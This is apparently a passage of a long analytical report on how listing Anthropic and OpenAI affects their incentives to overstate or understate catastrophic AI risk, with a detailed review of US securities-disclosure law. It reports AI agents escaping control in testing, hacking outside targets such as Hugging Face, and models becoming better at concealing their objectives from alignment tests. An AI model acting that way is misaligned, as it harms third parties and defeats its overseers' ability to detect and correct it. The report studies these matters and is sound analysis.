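Most of these incentives existed when the companies were private. OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in March 2026, more than Anthropic raised from its IPO and the accompanying sale of non-voting shares combined. If talk of danger helps to raise money, OpenAI already had a reason to use it then. Staff at private companies can also profit from a high valuation. In June, Altman announced that OpenAI employees could sell shares at $687.69 each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

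A listing changes the audience for a company's warnings. A large private investor can ask for a demonstration, question the engineers and read confidential test results. A small investor buying shares through a phone app can do none of this, and may take a vivid warning as a sign that the technology is powerful. Public markets also have more money to invest. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in April that they were "much bigger than the private markets", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Warnings of danger therefore probably become a stronger signal of capability after a listing, at least among individual investors. Professional investors soon have quarterly revenue figures to go on and should pay less attention to dramatic warnings.

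A listing makes it easier for shareholders to profit from regulation that hurts rivals. In a private company, they might have to wait years for higher profits or the next funding round. In a listed one, the share price can rise as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, and insiders whose lock-ups have ended can sell. But the company would gain from such a law whether or not it was listed, so a listing mostly changes how soon the owners get the money.

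A company's reputation with its staff may matter more after a listing. While a company is private, employees often stay because they can't easily sell their shares. Once they can, they have less financial reason to stay, so the company has to rely more on their sense of mission to keep them. Executives then have a reason to keep stressing the danger inside the company, even if they tone it down for investors.

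Customers' demand for defensive AI shouldn't change much, since a bank's fear of hackers doesn't depend on who owns Anthropic's shares.

### Do the companies mean it?

Fears of catastrophic risk from AI long predate AI companies' share prices. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page debate about superintelligence in October 2013. Amodei took part in it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of AI developers to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (Goedecke) traces the wider belief to the mid-2000s, when any talk of AI sounded like science fiction.

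This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about how he emphasizes that fear, because an executive with a steady belief still chooses when to voice it, to whom and how forcefully, and a share price could influence those choices. The people running the industry would also sound more alarmed than the field as a whole, without exaggerating, if investors preferred founders whose sincere fears happened to make a good pitch.

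Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. A company leader who gives similar odds therefore agrees with a large part of the field. An IPO gives academics no new reason to think their subject is momentous, though they, too, may like to think so.

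Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Alexander reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions too, and wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". His departure made Anthropic look reckless ten weeks before it listed, so it is unlikely to have been part of a marketing campaign. In *The real reason not to IPO*, Albergotti (2026) also rejects the claim, common in Silicon Valley and Washington, that the warnings are a coordinated "psyop". The warnings have also made political enemies for the companies.

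However, resignations are better evidence about the people who resign than about their former employers. Executives who stay and hold shares have made no such sacrifice, and their conduct puzzles critics most, since one might expect people who feared a technology not to hurry to build it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within two weeks in June both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public.

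Goedecke gives the usual explanation for why people who fear superintelligence would still race to build it. Many researchers expect someone to build it whatever they do, and some think the first to succeed could stop everyone else, so they conclude that careful people should get there first. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that racing ahead is equally consistent with sincere fear and with hype. A developer's response to a binding agreement would reveal more. Someone who believed the warnings should accept a slowdown that applied to all developers, even if it hurt profits, while someone who used the warnings to sell products would look for a way out once the terms began to cost money. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which places some burden on the company now. His call for a joint slowdown requires little of it until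 others agree.

### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

OpenAI gave several reasons for waiting, and safety became the main public one only in September. Two days after the company filed its confidential draft in June 2026, The Information reported a message in which Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026), Altman wrote that the faster AI seemed likely to start improving itself, the better it might be to delay the listing, because the world could change in surprising ways and there might be good reasons to be private during that time. He added that the need for money to buy computing power could bring the listing forward.

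On June 25, however, the New York Times reported, citing three people involved in the discussions, that OpenAI had been aiming to list in the second half of 2026 but was now leaning towards 2027. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing sooner at a lower valuation and waiting for $1 trillion, and he called anything lower a "nonstarter". The advisers also worried about weak technology markets and about SpaceX, whose shares had dropped from a high of $202 to $153. After the news, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell 13% in a day.

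In August, Friar, OpenAI's CFO, told staff that the company would be listed in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company freedom over timing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and she told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first. OpenAI's losses had widened sharply by then.

On September 11, three days after Coxon resigned, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently hacked targets including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) called the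 safety fears valid but wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present problems.

The explanations lead to different predictions about when OpenAI will list.

| Reason for waiting | OpenAI should list when | It should keep waiting even if |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Investors will pay $1 trillion | Fears about safety fade |
| Self-improving AI | Self-improvement looks distant, or the company badly needs cash | Investors will pay $1 trillion |
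| Safety | Developers and governments agree on what safety requires | Investors will pay $1 trillion |

Between June and September, all of these reasons favoured waiting, so the delay alone can't show which of them mattered, and several may have. They also overlap, because a public panic about AI could lower the price investors would pay for shares. When Altman said the timing depended on "what the moment is like in society", he could have meant public safety, the public mood or demand for shares.

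Altman mentioned self-improving AI two weeks before the valuation story appeared, so he did not make up that reason to cover for it. But the reasons given for the delay changed a good deal after June, while the expected listing date barely moved. By the September interview, OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 for more than two months, so the alarm over safety may only have ruled out the earlier date that Friar had left open. This suggests that safety was not the main cause of the original delay, though it could have become a sufficient reason later.

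The accounts also had different audiences. Altman's June message and Friar's August remarks addressed employees, who wanted to know when they could sell. Altman's September remarks addressed the public during a week of alarming news. The Times' sources were anonymous and may have had their own interests. If price was the real reason, Altman overstated how much safety had influenced the decision, which is different from overstating the danger.

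Anthropic's listing has made it easier to test whether price kept Altman from listing OpenAI. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so investors will evidently pay that much for a frontier developer. They might not pay it for OpenAI, which has been growing more slowly and losing more money. Bankers' private estimates from early September would be better evidence. If they valued OpenAI at over $1 trillion that week and Altman still declined to list, price was not his reason.

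## Why might a listed AI company understate the danger?

A company that warns about its own technology gives governments, customers and plaintiffs reasons to act against it. People may also ask why it keeps building something it calls dangerous. Any of these reactions can cost shareholders money, so executives have reasons to describe the danger as smaller than they believe it is.

### Governments might believe the warning

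The worst restriction for a frontier developer is an order to stop training. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson then said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. In October eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and asked courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody can yet guarantee that, so such an order could amount to an indefinite ban.

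These cases don't show that silence is safer. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and the state's case might be weaker if the company had been more candid.

Executives should also worry more about a restriction on Anthropic alone than about one that applies to every developer. A general limit on training would reduce Anthropic's future profits but leave its rivals no better off, while an order against Anthropic alone would send its customers to those rivals. A company that warns more loudly than its competitors is easier to single out for such an order.

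### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Officials might investigate the company, enforce rules against it but not its rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei in a post in September. It said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

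The company was already in a dispute of this kind that began over a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier's product that threatens national security, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

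Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its IPO, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had blacklisted the company under two laws. An appeals court upheld one designation, but in August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the other as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. The Pentagon remains free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

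On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

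The courts disagree about why the government acted. If Lin is right, Anthropic lost business partly because of what it said about safety. If the appeals judges are right, the cause was its contract terms, and softer public statements would not have helped. The dispute also concerned weapons and surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about whether warning of a catastrophe loses a company business. But executives at other AI companies may not draw these distinctions. They have seen a competitor report billions in lost business after a public argument about safety. Still, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so the damage was evidently survivable.

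### Customers and insurers

Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. A warning about the models themselves could have the same effect. If a hospital reads that AI systems sometimes conceal their objectives, it might refuse to buy a system unless the supplier agrees to pay for any damage the system causes.

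Warnings can raise a company's costs more directly by increasing its insurance premiums. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model will cause an accident costing $1 billion. It needs to charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected loss. If a warning raises its estimate to 1%, the minimum becomes $10 million. Insurance may not exist for the largest harms. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

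An insurer writing a one-year policy has little reason to care about superintelligence in the 2030s but a strong reason to care about a model that escaped its test environment last month. A company buying insurance therefore has more reason to play down recent failures than distant dangers.

The public's general dislike of AI seems harder to hide, and Anthropic apparently didn't try to hide it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reports that the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was answering potential investors' questions in San Francisco in August, and that people familiar with the matter told CNBC the prospectus would discuss public hostility to AI companies.

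### Warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They say the unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

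Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. It quotes Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs comment on these warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

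Risk factors in a prospectus help protect a company from investors who might later complain that nobody warned them. But people who want to stop Anthropic from building its product cited its prospectus's warning about insurance in court 17 days after Anthropic published it.

Still, saying less would probably not have kept any of these companies out of the suit. The plaintiffs also sued Meta, although the remark they quote from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is much milder. He said that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Many of the other quotations are years old, and the companies can't erase them by going quiet now. The plaintiffs also rely on recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computers. The case gives executives a reason to be careful about new statements, but those who have already spoken have less to gain from silence.

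California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable. It also calls OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards misleading. Plaintiffs can thus use a warning to argue that a company knew about a danger, and a reassurance to argue that it deceived people. Shareholders of a listed company can also sue if it misleads them. A lawyer guarding against all of these claims would probably advise executives to be vague.

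### The cost of acting on a warning

If a company says that its next model could cause a catastrophe, people will expect it to delay the model. Delay is expensive for a company that has promised to buy huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data center spending by 2033, according to Nolan's *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (January 2026). Spread evenly over eight years, that is $175 billion a year, or about $44 billion for every three months of delay. OpenAI would have to pay this even during a delay, though not all of it would be wasted, because the computers could run its existing models for customers. The bank HSBC projected that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, even if its revenue reached $213 billion.

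Fixed costs also magnify the effect of a delay on profits. Suppose a developer has sales of $20 billion a quarter and costs of $18 billion that it can't cut quickly, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If postponing a model reduces sales by 10%, the profit disappears. A private company would lose just as much, but it could explain the drop to a few large investors in confidence, while a listed company has to publish it, perhaps just before its staff can sell their shares.

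Each developer would lose less by delaying if they all slowed down together. But when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly agreed to "pace the frontier", AI users in Florida and California sued them, alleging that they were illegally restraining competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The companies also face a suit for refusing to stop. An executive who expects both kinds of suit has a reason not to describe the danger as one that requires a response.

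Shareholders may also prefer a dangerous launch to a delay because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose that launching a model three months early would earn $3 billion and add a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, its shareholders expect to lose at most 1% of that, or $2 billion, so they gain on average from launching early, while everyone else bears the other $8 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and courts would make it pay in full, its shareholders expect to lose the whole $10 billion and should prefer to wait. A rich company has more reason to be careful, but only about accidents it could afford and would have to pay for.

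### From decisions to words

Altman foresaw this conflict in 2023, when he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI would not go public soon. He said that after developing superintelligence, OpenAI would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely". He called the chance of someday having to make such a decision "nontrivial" and did not want Wall Street to sue him over it, according to Shin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (2023). He gave no example, but refusing to sell a finished model worth billions would presumably be one. When Altman cited safety as a reason to postpone OpenAI's listing in September 2026, he was returning to an argument he had made more than three years earlier, so he is less likely to have invented it to hide worries about the share price.

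Altman was talking about pressure on a company's decisions. Shareholders might accept those decisions but still want the company to describe the danger more gently. A company could resist one kind of pressure and give in to the other, for example by postponing a dangerous model at great cost but telling investors that the delay was routine.

Investor pressure on a company's decisions can also lead it to understate risk, even if no investor asks it to. Suppose tests show that a new model is surprisingly good at attacking power grids. The safety team wants three more months, but the company has promised investors a launch this quarter, so executives release the model with extra filters. If the safety report calls the test results alarming, readers will ask why the company went ahead, so the writer describes the remaining risk as acceptable.

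Executives may come to believe their company's understated description of the danger. People who have made an expensive decision often look for evidence that they were right, and they may demand stronger proof of danger than of safety. The company would then be reporting what it sincerely believed, so its internal messages would contain no evidence of deception. An outsider with the original test results could still show that the report understated the danger relative to the evidence.

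### How to understate without lying

A company can make a danger sound smaller while keeping every sentence true. The examples here are invented.

| Method | A full account | A softer version |
|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | Our model broke into a supplier's server | Unauthorized access was obtained during testing |
| Generic wording | Our newest model hid its aims in 3 of 100 tests | AI systems may behave in unexpected ways |
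| Hypothetical phrasing | Criminals used our model to steal data in March | Criminals could misuse our models |
| Averages | The model failed both tests involving biological weapons | The model passed 38 of 40 safety tests |

A company may soften its account in good faith, leaving out details to avoid helping attackers or to protect a victim's privacy. One check is whether it gives the full account to somebody, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator.

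Real documents often mix candour with vagueness. Anthropic said in its prospectus, in a sentence Nolan quotes, that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities". That sentence is candid that the harm had already happened, but in it Anthropic didn't say whose AI the attackers used. Anthropic had itself reported a year earlier that state-backed hackers had used Claude, so well-informed readers knew this, but a small investor might not have.

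OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and with redacted messages that described some incidents only in general terms. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the incidents were serious.

A company preparing for an IPO could use the quiet period as an excuse to avoid questions about a worrying test. It could say that its lawyers had forbidden executives to talk, and outsiders would find that hard to check. But during its quiet period, Anthropic still showed a cemetery in a television commercial, and Amodei called for a slowdown.

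A company can also avoid bad news by running fewer tests. Suppose that each test of a new model has a 20% chance of producing an alarming result, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alarming result is 89% with ten tests and 49% with three. If a company ran only three tests and none was alarming, it could truthfully report that it had found nothing, but its model would be no safer than if it had run all ten.

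A company can understate the danger without intending to deceive. If it monitors its models poorly, it has fewer incidents to report. California says that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days later. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. A run of reassuring results could therefore mean that the models have improved or that the tests have stopped working. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which tests a company ran, which it dropped and how often it detected problems that testers had planted.

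### Why hiding a danger may backfire

A frontier developer may find it hard to keep a dangerous test result secret. If 50 employees know about it and each has a 2% chance of telling outsiders, independently of the others, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. Staff have spoken out before. Jacob Coxon did so when he left Anthropic, and the California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

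Employees speak less freely if they have something to lose. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic on a forum for effective altruists, accuses the company of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing off only after public criticism of OpenAI for a similar practice. Share ownership can also keep people quiet. An employee who plans to sell shares after the next earnings report would lose money if a scandal lowered the share price before then.

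Exposure can also cost a company more than disclosure would have. Suppose revealing a dangerous flaw would reduce the company's value by 3%, but somebody else exposing it later would reduce it by 15%. Hiding the flaw then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. An executive who will sell within six months might face a 5% chance of exposure before selling, while a founder who plans to stay for ten years might face a 50% chance. The threat of exposure should therefore restrain Anthropic's founders more than employees who expect to sell soon.

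This argument is weakest for the largest harms. A company that plays down a small chance of catastrophe will probably never face the consequences, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. If it does happen, the fall in the share price may matter much less than the other harm.

A company known for its warnings would also look suspicious if it stopped giving them. The State of AI, a publication about the industry, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk at little risk to itself, and that a prospectus changed this because the company is liable for what it says there. If Anthropic's filings expressed much less concern soon after listing, without new evidence, readers would wonder whether it had meant the earlier warnings or was now hiding something. Readers can compare each annual report with the last, which makes it risky to delete a warning but puts much less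 pressure on the company to strengthen one. Executives could leave the same paragraph in place for years while their own test results got worse, and a reader who looked only for changes in the text would not notice.

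## What must a company tell investors about a catastrophic risk?

No American securities rule deals specifically with catastrophes. A company selling shares must describe the material risks of the investment and must not mislead investors about any material fact. Whether it must mention a small chance of disaster therefore depends mostly on what counts as material.

### When is a danger material?

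The standard definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, arranged to acquire the whole company. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's influence and the fairness of the price. An appeals court agreed, saying that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that definition as too broad. A fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important, because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Marshall feared that under a looser definition, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury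 the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

The total mix includes what investors already know. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) suggested that if Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, the contradiction with Hubinger's statement might expose it to more legal trouble than candour would. That seems right if Anthropic claimed in the prospectus to have such a plan. But if it left the point out, Hubinger's statement would help Anthropic, because investors could hardly complain that the company had hidden something he had already published.

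In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Basic had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it had been meeting with a potential buyer. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed the buyer's eventual offer of $46 a share. The Court endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's reasoning that a merger is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". News of merger talks could therefore be material even when the talks would probably fail.

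A technological disaster could also destroy a company. At its offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 0.1% chance that a failure of its models would make the shares worthless costs shareholders about $1.1 billion on average. A 50% chance of a $2 billion fine costs them slightly less, $1 billion. By Friendly's reasoning, Anthropic's lawyers should take the remote disaster at least as seriously as the much likelier fine. But each risk lowers the value of an $83 share by only about eight cents, and a judge might decide that a reasonable investor wouldn't care about either. The Court refused to set a numerical threshold.

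The probability of an AI disaster is harder to estimate than that of a merger. In *Basic*, the Court told judges to assess a merger's probability by looking for signs of serious interest among a company's leaders, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be a board paper about losing control of a model, or a halted training run. Such evidence would show that executives took the danger seriously, but not how likely it was. A careful company would also have more of this evidence than a reckless one, so a court could wrongly conclude that the careful company faced the greater risk.

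### Why extinction does not fit the test

If magnitude means harm to the company, no risk could be more material than human extinction. But extinction would also destroy an investor's other assets, so the risk gives investors almost no reason to choose one share over another. State of AI concludes that competent lawyers could argue either that a warning about extinction is hugely material or that it is "a category error".

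A catastrophic risk is arguably material even if knowing about it would not change an investor's decision. Under *TSC*, a fact only has to be likely to have real significance in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. Some people refuse to buy tobacco shares however profitable they are, and they might object more strongly to owning shares in a company that could kill everyone.

The SEC and the courts have usually assumed that a reasonable investor cares about financial returns. In the 1970s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, pressed the SEC to make companies disclose much more about the environmental harm they cause. The SEC mostly limited its requirements to what mattered financially, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1979.

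No one could sue after an extinction, so a lawsuit about extinction risk would also have to concern an earlier fall in the share price, perhaps after a leaked internal estimate led a government to restrict training. The shareholders' loss would then come from the restriction, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to describe extinction risk mainly as a source of regulation and bad publicity. State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe it this way, but Anthropic also directly mentioned the possible existential risk to humanity.

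### The required disclosures

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make buying their shares "speculative or risky" (FindLaw, *(Item 105) Risk factors*). They must explain concisely how each risk affects them and put generic risks at the end. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's discussion was about six times the 15-page threshold.

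Item 105 doesn't require companies to give probabilities, so a company can comply by writing that its model could help terrorists and that this would hurt the business.

Item 303 covers management's discussion of the company's finances. BCLP's *The Supreme Court Considers Item 303 Violations* explains that companies must describe "any known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on results. The SEC has said that "reasonably likely" is a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". Unlike the test in *Basic*, this rule does not let an enormous magnitude make up for a tiny probability. A 0.1% chance of ruin would probably fall outside Item 303 but could still belong among the risk factors. Item 303 would cover rising insurance costs or a regulator's likely order to pause training.

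### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. Buyers can sue over a material error without proving that the company intended to deceive them or that they relied on the error, according to Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*. The company has very few defences. Its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a personal reason to question the company closely about its safety tests.

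Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers much more. It prohibits deception "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *Report on the Possible Impact of Halliburton II*. It can apply to what a chief executive says in an interview, an essay or a social media post. But investors must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was at least seriously reckless.

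| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The registration statement | Any statement connected with trading in the shares |
| Who can sue | Buyers whose shares came from the offering | People who bought or sold at a price the deception distorted |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant to a false statement of fact | Intent or serious recklessness |
| Omitting a required fact | Can be enough | Enough only if it makes another statement misleading |
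| Damages | No more than the offer price per share | The loss that the deception caused |

In the earlier example, testers honestly missed a published method. If their company's prospectus said that its model added little to a web search for someone making a pathogen, the company could be liable under Section 11, because that statement of fact was wrong. If an executive made the same honest mistake in an interview a year later, it would not violate Rule 10b-5, which requires proof about what the company knew or believed as well as proof that the statement was wrong.

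Section 11 protects only investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over, as the Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about the messaging company Slack. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their own shares on the first day, so someone who bought on the exchange may be unable to show whether their shares came from the IPO or from an employee.

Open Casebook notes that Congress imposed very strict pleading requirements on Rule 10b-5 suits in 1995. Investors must now set out facts that strongly suggest deception before they can demand a company's internal documents. This is a problem for claims about catastrophic risk, because the best evidence of what executives believed is usually in those documents, and investors may have to get it from a former employee instead.

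Investors don't each have to prove that they read the misleading statement. The Court held in *Basic* that most public information affects the share price, so judges can presume that people who trade at that price rely on that information. This presumption makes it practical to bring a class action, a single lawsuit that covers everyone affected. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the truth had already reached the market. Investors must still prove that the deception caused their loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. If a dangerous test result stays secret, or comes out on a day when the shares rise, they may have no case.

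### Opinions, silence and vague promises

Most of what companies say about catastrophe is opinion. The Supreme Court considered liability for statements of opinion in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a nursing-home drug supplier that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. According to Faegre Drinker's summary of the ruling, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable under Section 11 if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

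A company that writes "we believe this model is safe to release" implies that competent people have checked. If executives had cancelled the tests, the statement could mislead investors even if the executives sincerely believed it. Companies don't have to report every internal disagreement, though. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court said that a company might not need to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues disagreed. A company might likewise be able to omit one new researcher's fear of extinction, but it would be much harder to justify omitting the considered view of the person who leads its alignment research.

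A company is often legally safer saying nothing than saying something incomplete. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict that fuel's use in shipping. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5 because the company had not discussed the threat as Item 303 required. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that such an omission supports a suit under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert.

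A company that says it passed 38 of 40 safety tests, without mentioning that both failures involved biological weapons, is telling a half-truth that investors can sue over. If it never discusses its tests, it is much harder to sue. But Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* points out that saying nothing at all can still create liability under Section 11, which covers the prospectus, and that the SEC can act when a company leaves out required information. A company therefore has more legal freedom to stay silent about a danger after it has issued its prospectus.

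Listed companies also get protection for forecasts. Since 1995 a safe harbor has blocked many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded IPOs from this safe harbor, so Anthropic could not use it for predictions in its prospectus, though under an older doctrine judges sometimes protect forecasts that come with specific warnings. Anthropic can use the safe harbor for predictions about future models when it reports its annual results. A claim that its safeguards blocked every attack last month would not qualify, because it is about the past.

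Courts also disregard a company's vague praise of itself, which lawyers call puffery. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by JPMorgan Chase shareholders over the bank's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The judges thought the bank's claims about its integrity and disciplined risk management were too general for investors to rely on. Courts would probably treat "We take safety extremely seriously" the same way. "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is specific enough to be proved false. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the first statement, although investors learn nothing from it.

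### Calling a danger hypothetical after it has happened

In March 2018 Google's staff found that a flaw in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its annual report that privacy failures could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The press revealed the flaw in October, the share price fell and shareholders sued.

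The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed the central claims to proceed in 2021. It said that warning that something might happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. The court also reasoned that the flaw still mattered to investors after Google fixed it, because Google's business depended on users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

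The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. Facebook argued that the warning was still accurate because the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The judges ruled two to one that the warning could be misleading even though the size of the harm was unknown. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and heard arguments, but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it.

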